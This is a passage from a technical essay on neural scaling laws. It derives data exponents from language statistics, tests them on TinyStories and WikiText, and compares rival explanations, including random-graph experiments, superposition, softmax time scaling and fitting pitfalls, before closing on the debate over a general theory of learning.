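The correlation between tokens h positions apart can be described by a matrix with one row and one column for each vocabulary entry. Each cell is the frequency with which a pair of entries occurs at that distance, minus the frequency expected if the two tokens were independent. The matrix's largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance, and the theory assumes that it decays as h^(-β).

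**Detection.** Estimating this matrix from n tokens adds noise of order n^(-1/2). The correlation is visible if h^(-β) is larger than the noise, up to a constant, so the usable context is

h* ∝ n^(1/(2β))

**Entropy.** Let H_h be the lowest loss that any predictor could reach from the previous h tokens alone. It falls as h grows, because additional context can only help. The theory assumes that

H_h − H_∞ ∝ h^(-γ)

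**Loss.** If the model makes nearly the best possible use of the context within h*, its loss is close to the entropy at h*. Therefore

L − L_∞ ∝ (h*)^(-γ) ∝ n^(-γ/(2β)), so α_D = γ/(2β)

The Random Hierarchy Model is a special case in which β = ln m/ln s and γ = ln(1/f)/ln s, and their ratio determines the exponent derived from the steps. For the grammar with v = 32 and m = 8, β is 3, γ is 2 and α_D is again 1/3.

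The step from entropy to loss needs an extra condition. Once there are enough data to detect a correlation at distance h, the model still has to learn to use it. Suppose the remaining error at that distance falls as (n/h^(2β))^(-δ). The token at distance h can lower the entropy by about h^(-γ−1), so all the distances up to h* together add

n^(-δ)·Σ_h h^(2βδ−γ−1)

If δ is larger than γ/(2β), the most distant usable tokens dominate the sum, which then falls as n^(-γ/(2β)), just like the entropy term. If δ is smaller, the sum falls only as n^(-δ) and determines the exponent. The general result is

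α_D = min(δ, γ/(2β))

The prediction from text alone therefore holds only if the model learns quickly within the usable context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods, shallow networks and models that only count word sequences to learn too slowly, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with h.

### Measuring the two exponents

They tested the theory on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They tokenized both with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

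Measuring β requires only counting. For TinyStories, a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes to the correlations at 15 distances between 1 and 200 tokens gave β = 0.88 ± 0.06. WikiText's correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens, with a bump at around 10, and another at longer distances. A fit to the first range gave β = 0.94 ± 0.16.

The group could not measure γ by counting, because there are already about 550 billion possible contexts of three tokens, so they used trained language models. A model's average loss on tokens with exactly h predecessors is never below H_h, and it approaches H_h as the training set grows. They trained models on more and more text until the losses at short contexts stopped changing, then fitted a power law to the loss as a function of h. TinyStories gave γ = 0.325 ± 0.003 from contexts of 1 to 16 tokens. On WikiText, only the first three points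 had clearly converged, and they gave γ = 0.265 ± 0.016.

Estimates of γ were consistent across several kinds of transformer, Mamba (a network without attention), and a method based on matching text against the corpus. This suggests that γ reflects the text and not just the trained models used to estimate it. In 2016, Takahira and colleagues found a similar exponent, 0.23, by compressing text, mostly news articles, character by character.

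The predictions are

TinyStories: α_D = 0.325/(2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185
WikiText: α_D = 0.265/(2 × 0.94) ≈ 0.141

Halving the reducible loss should therefore take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for WikiText. Varying β by one standard error moves the WikiText figure between 65 and 390.

### Comparison with trained models

To measure the exponents directly, the group trained a separate model for each dataset size. Most were GPT-2-style transformers with 98 million parameters, but for WikiText the group also tried models with 274 million and 600 million. They repeated the TinyStories experiments with models in the style of Meta's LLaMA. They trained the GPT-2-style models for 8 to 20 passes over the data and tuned the optimiser settings, so that only the amount of data would limit performance.

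The first test concerned the shape of the loss curves. The theory predicts that the loss at context length h equals h^(-γ) times a function of n/h^(2β). The raw curves for different h lie far apart, but rescaling both axes with the measured β and γ brought them almost onto a single curve for both corpora. The match became visibly worse when β was outside its error range. This test is more demanding than checking a single slope, because two exponents have to align all the curves.

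For the second test, they took the lowest loss at each dataset size across models with different context lengths. They fitted a line through the results for the smallest datasets, then added larger datasets one at a time. The measured ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, and the predicted ranges are plus or minus one standard error.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
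| Measured, first 5 sizes | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 sizes | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, first 10 sizes | 0.163–0.181 | none |
| Measured, first 12 sizes | 0.149–0.175 | none |

The intervals overlap throughout, but the TinyStories exponent drifts down as the fit includes larger datasets. The group expects departures when the usable context is nearly as long as the model's window. The WikiText prediction is too uncertain to be a sharp test.

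For the LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, however, the curves aligned best with β at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. The lower value would imply an exponent of 0.25, yet the models' total loss still followed the predicted 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

They also checked the fast-learning condition on TinyStories, for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They looked only at datasets at least ten times larger than the detection threshold, where any further improvement must come from better use of the context already available. At every context length, the loss approached its limit faster than n^(-0.185). This result depends on an estimated limit for each curve, which they chose to give the best power-law fit.

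Both γ and the measured α_D come from fits without a constant floor term, so the prediction and the measurement are roughly comparable with each other, but not with Hoffmann's 0.28.

### How far the formula reaches

The theory still derives a third power law from two in the data. It improves on most earlier derivations because those two can be measured separately from the learning curve, and no earlier theory had predicted a language model's data exponent from its corpus. The prediction still requires some training, since measuring γ took well-trained models on the largest available dataset. In principle, one large training run is enough, whereas fitting a learning curve takes many.

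Why β and γ have these values remains open. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) finds that the influence of earlier context on prediction falls as a power of distance, with an average exponent of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across ten corpora. This exponent is not β, but if β is similarly uniform, differences in α_D between corpora come mainly from γ. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a competing explanation for γ. It attributes the slow decline of entropy in long contexts to uncertainty about which grammar produced the text, which shrinks as the context grows. Power laws in the data may not be necessary for scaling laws, since some experiments find scaling laws without them.

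The tests cover a small range. With the largest datasets, the usable context was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens with context windows of 100,000 or more. With β = 0.94, ten thousand times as much text would extend the usable context about 130-fold, to thousands of tokens. However, the slope of the WikiText correlations changes at about 32 tokens. According to the theory, the scaling exponent should change when the usable context passes that point, unless γ changes to compensate, but the experiments did not reach far enough to show this.

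The theory also doesn't include model size or compute. The group used large enough networks and trained them for long enough that neither size nor training time limited the loss, so the formula gives α_D but not α_N or α_t, and it can't be used to work out how to divide a compute budget.

Nor is the detection threshold a limit for every learner. On the Random Hierarchy Model, Cagnetta and colleagues compared transformers with convolutional networks whose layers matched the tree. Each transformer step took m² times as much data as the last, as in the original theory. The convolutional network needed only m times as much, so its exponent was twice as large:

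α_D = ln(1/f)/ln m

A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so it can learn the lowest-level rules from the group nearest the last symbol, where correlations are strongest, and then recognise hidden symbols throughout the string. These hidden symbols correlate more strongly with the last symbol than the raw groups do, so the network can use distant context before the pairwise correlations between tokens become detectable. For v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2, the predicted exponent rises from 0.5 to 1, and the data needed for the fourth level fall from about 350,000 strings to about 22,000.

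The measured curves agreed with both formulas. Switching the transformer's optimiser from Adam to plain SGD shifted its curve but didn't change the slope. A network with the same local connections as the convolutional network, but separate weights at each position, improved as fast as the convolutional network for two steps and then slowed to the transformer's rate, so the shared weights account for most of the gain. In these experiments the architecture changed the exponent on identical data, which limits how far the data alone can explain scaling. The convolutional network had the grammar's tree built into its layout, and nobody knows of an architecture that fits natural language equally well. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues think a learner with a larger exponent on real text could exist but hasn't been discovered.

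## Rival explanations of the same power law, and the tests between them

Suppose a network's test loss falls as n^(-1/3), where n is the number of training examples. Three of the models described so far can produce this curve: kernel regression without noise, if the target power falls as i^(-4/3); memorisation, if the items follow a Zipf distribution with z = 1/2; and a smooth target on a 12-dimensional data manifold, by the 4/d rule. A good fit to the curve therefore can't show which of these models, if any, describes the network.

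### Why the curve does not identify its cause

Novikov adds a further source of power laws, which is averaging. Suppose each learner in a group improves exponentially, with an error of e^(-rt), and the rates r follow a gamma distribution with shape k and scale s. The group's average error is then

(1 + s·t)^(-k)

At late times this formula is a power law with exponent k, although no single learner follows a power law. It also applies inside one network if the network's error is gamma-distributed over the decay rates of its modes. Novikov cites data on cognitive training and factory assembly times as evidence that human learning rates follow a gamma distribution.

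He concludes that it is practically impossible to tell from a learning curve whether its shape comes from variation among learners, a power-law spectrum or a heavy tail of rare situations, and that it is a mistake to infer a learner's inner workings from the curve. This also weakens his own thesis that the curve mainly reflects the environment, since variation among learners is not part of the environment. But his conclusion applies only to passively observed curves. An experimenter can also change the training data and see how the curve changes.

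### Changing the training data

The memorising learner with z = 1/2 and the kernel regression with b = 4/3 both have a data exponent of 1/3. We can remove every item beyond the 10,000th most common from the training set and leave the test set unchanged. The removed items make up 10,000^(-1/2), or 1%, of the data. With 10,000 training examples, the memorising learner's error is about 0.05 either way. With 100 million examples, its error stays at 0.01 instead of falling to 0.0024, because it has never seen the removed items.

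In the kernel regression, every example contains some amount of every feature, so there are no rare items to remove. Discarding the least likely 1% of inputs therefore barely changes the spectrum, and the loss rises by about 0.3%, which is the effect of having 1% less data.

Another test is to choose the training examples instead of sampling them at random. Random sampling mostly gives the memorising learner common items that it has already memorised. Showing it each of the n most common items once leaves only the rarer items unlearned, so the error falls as n^(-z) instead of n^(-z/(1+z)). Kernel regression can't improve its exponent this way when the target's weights are random. Each label gives one equation for the weights, so n labels determine at most n combinations of them, and random examples already determine a number of modes proportional to n.

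| Training set | Memorising learner, z = 1/2 | Kernel regression, b = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|
| random sample | n^(-1/3) | n^(-1/3) |
| rarest 1% removed | flattens at 0.01 | about 0.3% higher |
| best choice of examples | n^(-1/2) | n^(-1/3) |

Novikov works out the best training mix for examples drawn at random from a short list of items. Suppose four items make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the cases the learner meets in use. With two training examples, the best mix leaves out the two rarest items, and the learner then knows the answer in 61% of cases. Copying the mix in use gives 58%, and equal shares give 44%. With 20 examples, equal shares are nearly optimal at 99.7%, and copying the mix in use gives 97.6%.

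The contrast between the two models depends on the features being present in every example. If each input is a single word, as in the bigram model, the eigenvalues are the word frequencies and the two explanations are the same. Real text is presumably somewhere in between, so an experiment of this kind would measure how much each mechanism contributes rather than show that only one is correct.

### Power laws from random graphs

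The explanations based on spectra and item frequencies, and the language-statistics theory, all trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether the loss can follow a power law without one in the data. They generated a random graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges by connecting each pair of nodes with the same small probability. A random walk on the graph moves at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current node. Each node is a token, each walk is a sequence, and a two-layer transformer has to predict the next node.

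These data contain no power law. Each node has about 13 neighbours, with little variation, so all tokens are about equally common. Correlations between tokens decay exponentially with distance. The eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix, which records the edges, follow a semicircle distribution.

The loss followed power laws anyway. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each curve with its own floor and found average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The best exponential fits had mean squared errors about 7 times as large for model size and 24 times as large for data. The results were similar on a graph where the number of neighbours per node does follow a power law, though the fits for model size were slightly worse.

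They then moved step by step towards real language, training the same kind of transformer on text generated by a bigram model, on text generated by one- and two-layer transformers, and on real web pages. The floor is an estimate of each source's entropy, which falls as the text becomes more predictable.

| Training data | Floor (nats) | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
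| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Defenders of data-based theories can answer that the random graph poses a classical problem, because the transformer has to learn a finite table of about 107,000 transition probabilities. Simply counting transitions would give an excess loss proportional to 1/n, as with any model that has a fixed number of parameters. Hutter argued that only exponents well below 1/2 need a special explanation, and the exponents on the graph are well above that. The exponents also change with the data. The size exponent roughly halves between bigram text and real text, with the same architecture, vocabulary and training method.

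The experiment disproves the claim that a power law in the loss requires one in the data, but it leaves open whether power laws in language set the exponents of language models. Nobody has explained why the transformer's data exponent in the experiment is 0.75 when counting would give 1. Barkeshli and colleagues did not measure the network's internal activations, but they suggest that a power law might develop there during training even when the data have none. If it does, a spectral theory could still apply, but to the spectrum of the activations instead of the data.

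### More features than dimensions

Another challenge comes from the geometry of a network's internal representations. A language model has to represent tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, as directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap, which interpretability researchers call superposition.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) presents a toy model in which a network compresses sparse features into m numbers and reconstructs them. When superposition is weak, the network represents the m most common features along perpendicular directions and ignores the rest. The loss is then the total weight of the ignored features, so its exponent depends on their frequencies, as in the theory of skills.

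When superposition is strong, the network represents every feature and the loss comes from interference between them. Take two random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions. The squared components of one along any set of m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so by symmetry the average squared overlap with the other vector is 1/m. A cleverer arrangement hardly helps. For V vectors, the average squared overlap between pairs is at least

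(V − m)/(m·(V − 1))

With 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, this minimum is only 1.5% below 1/m. The loss from interference is therefore proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the width halves the loss.

Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of openly available language models, and the loss fell as width increased, with an exponent of about 0.9. Hoffmann's fit, in which loss falls with parameter count with an exponent of 0.34, is also compatible with the theory. Parameter count grows as the square of width if depth is fixed, and as the cube if depth grows in proportion to width, so the equivalent exponent for width is between 0.68 and 1.02.

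This agreement is real support, but width can't be the only thing that limits a model. Kaplan and colleagues compared a 6-layer transformer of width 4,288 with a 48-layer one of width 1,600 and found losses within 3% of each other. If interference alone set the size term, that term would be 2.7 times as large in the narrower model, so depth evidently limits the loss too. Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments on simplified text raise another difficulty. Over the widths they used, parameter count grew roughly as width to the power 1.3, so their size exponents correspond to about 1.3 in width for bigram text and 0.65 for real text. Superposition predicts 1 for both. These conversions are rough, but the difference between the two kinds of text suggests that the data still matter.

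### Universal laws for training time

Two papers from 2026 propose time exponents that do not depend on the data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied a student that learns to rescale 1,024 sparse features. Feature i is active with probability proportional to i^(-a), and the right output is the feature multiplied by i^(-c). Without superposition, the student has one weight for each feature and learns the common features first. This is regression on fixed features, with the time exponent

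α_t = (a + 2c − 1)/a

For a = 1.1 and c = 0, the exponent is 0.09.

To create superposition, Chen and colleagues compressed the features into 128, 256 or 512 numbers with a fixed random matrix, trained a second matrix on the compressed version, and expanded the result again. The exponent in the middle of training was then close to 1 for every a and c they tried. The random mixing gives each trained weight a signal from both common and rare features, so the student learns all features at about the same rate. After 1,000 units of training time, the student without superposition had learned about 400 features perfectly and had barely started on the others, whereas the compressed student had partly learned all 1,024. The compressed student's total error was lower then, but it eventually levelled off because compression loses information.

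Besides being compressed, the compressed student differs from the other student in having a trainable bias and a rectified linear unit on each output. Chen and colleagues note that the exponent of 1 appears only with these additions, and they can't explain why it takes that value. An exponent of 1 also doesn't identify superposition, because their formulas for students without superposition also give a loss of about 1/t when feature frequencies fall exponentially. Measured time exponents in language models are much lower, such as the 0.16 that Bordelon and colleagues found in transformers.

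*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) attributes the power law to the loss function instead. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function before calculating the cross-entropy. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1 − ε, the gradient on that token's score has size ε, so training slows down as the predictions improve. According to the paper, the gradients vanish as a power law when the target distribution is sharply peaked, and this alone makes the loss fall as a power law in training time, with exponent 1/3.

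Random walks do not test this theory, because about 13 next nodes are equally likely and the target is not peaked, whereas real text often has one very likely next token. In one-pass training, the exponents for time and data are the same, and the data exponents in the table above approach 1/3 as the text becomes more predictable. For four-layer transformers on real text, the exponent was 0.36. But a data-based theory can also explain this trend, since the structure of the text changes along with its predictability. A better test would keep the text fixed and replace the loss function. If the exponent stayed the same, softmax and cross-entropy could not be its cause.

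### How exponents are mismeasured

The rival theories often predict exponents that differ by 0.1 or less, and measurement errors can be larger than that. A constructed example shows why. Suppose the true law is

L = 1.8 + (n/n₀)^(-0.3)

and someone trains three models, on n₀ examples, on the largest dataset, and on a dataset halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. Three losses are just enough to calculate the floor, the exponent and the constant in front. Now let the middle loss be wrong by 0.01 nats, which is about 0.4%.

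| Fit | Exponent, largest dataset 10·n₀ | Exponent, largest dataset 100·n₀ |
|---|---|---|
| exact losses, fitted floor | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| middle loss 0.01 too high | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| middle loss 0.01 too low | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| exact first and last losses, floor set to zero | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Over a tenfold range, the error moves the estimated floor between 1.58 and 1.93, and the estimated increase in data needed to halve the reducible loss between 6 and 21 times. Every fitted curve with a floor passes through all three points, so the error can't be detected from the quality of the fit. More runs reduce the effect of random errors, but a wider range helps more because it shows where the curve bends. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) also uses a toy simulation to discuss how tricky these fits are.

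Setting the floor to zero causes the largest error in the table and affects published comparisons with theory. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia losses that Michaud and colleagues had used to test their theory of skills. Including a floor changed the size exponent by nearly a factor of two and reduced the mean squared error almost tenfold.

Even a fit with a floor depends on which runs it includes. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's data separately for each model size, the data exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, averaging 0.41, whereas the joint formula assumes a single value. They also found that the results depended on the range of the fit, which ordinary confidence intervals do not reflect. Some published intervals are too narrow even by ordinary standards. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* calculates that intervals as narrow as Hoffmann's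 would have required hundreds of thousands of runs, not about 400.

Estimates of the best model size also depend on which parameters are counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the difference between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules for the best model size to Kaplan's use of small models and exclusion of embedding parameters from the count. These parameters store the vectors for the tokens and make up a large share of a small model's total. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the effect with two-layer transformers. When they excluded embedding parameters, the best model size grew as C^0.74, where C is compute, close to Kaplan's rule, but when they included them, model size and data grew at almost the same rate.

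Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's law on two datasets. They then removed the discrepancy by counting the last layer's computation, changing the length of the warm-up period (when the step size rises), and tuning the optimiser separately for each model size. Bad tuning changes an exponent whenever it hurts some model sizes more than others. Barkeshli and colleagues saw a large effect of this kind when they switched to Yang and Hu's feature-learning scaling of weights and step sizes. On real text, the size exponent rose from 0.35 to 0.50, though they also changed the context length and batch size.

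Few published results allow others to check for such problems. *(Mis)Fitting*, by Li and colleagues, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted power laws, and found that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. If a measured exponent could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, it barely tests a theory that predicts 0.3. Tests that use more than one number, such as the alignment of loss curves in the language-statistics theory, are harder to pass by accident.

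### The dispute over a general theory

Theorists disagree about whether this competition between partial explanations will end in a general theory. Simon and colleagues argue that it will, and call that theory "learning mechanics". They compare it to the branches of physics that calculate how forces move objects. Training moves a network through its parameter space, and the gradients correspond to forces. The theory would predict averages and other summary quantities rather than individual weights, as statistical mechanics does for a gas rather than its individual molecules.

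They base their optimism partly on solved models, tractable limits and simple empirical laws like those described so far. Engineers also use some theory already, such as Yang and Hu's scaling, which lets them find a good step size on a small model and use it for a much wider one. Very different networks also often behave alike. For instance, image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. If many systems share a behaviour, its explanation should depend only on what they have in common, which makes a simple theory more likely.

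The most obvious objection is that capable researchers have tried for decades without finding such a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, so earlier theorists had far fewer phenomena to explain and fewer ways to check their answers. The field has also grown, and other major sciences took several decades to develop. These points explain the slow start but are not evidence that the theory will succeed. Better evidence comes from results that predict measurements not used in their derivation, though there are still few such results for scaling exponents.

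A second objection is that solvable models are far too simple to explain a large language model. Simon and colleagues concede that working up to language models will take a long time. They expect theories of separate parts to be useful before then, and point to methods for setting step sizes, designing optimisers and tracing a model's outputs to its training data. For scaling laws, this reply is only partly convincing. A step size can be useful without being exactly right, but a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the forecast when compute grows a thousandfold. Developers can also forecast by fitting a curve to small runs, which takes little compute.

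Other sceptics say that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of networks. Their case is strong, because most of the toy models derive the exponent from a property of the data that the models do not explain. Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both, a theory of data to describe its structure and a theory of networks to describe how they learn that structure. In the experiments with hierarchical grammars, a convolutional network and a transformer had different exponents on identical data, which supports this answer.

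The last objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI is unlikely to solve it suddenly on its own, and expect breakthroughs from scientists who use AI or work alongside it. They add that theory is already useful, and that people who oversee AI systems will need an account of them that people can understand. Their forecast about who will make the breakthroughs could soon prove wrong. The argument about oversight would still hold, because overseers would need to understand the theory even if an AI wrote it.

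Barkeshli and colleagues raise a problem that these replies do not cover, which is that every measured scaling law depends on the training method. Small models often do worse because training fails to find good weights, even though they exist. With the best possible optimiser and settings for each model size, the power law in size might disappear. A theory of scaling exponents would then describe current training methods, and would need revision whenever engineers found better ones. Simon and colleagues partly allow for this, saying that the exponents may depend on the optimiser and the architecture as well as the data. They list predicting the exponents as an unsolved problem and treat it as the decisive test for any theory of scaling.
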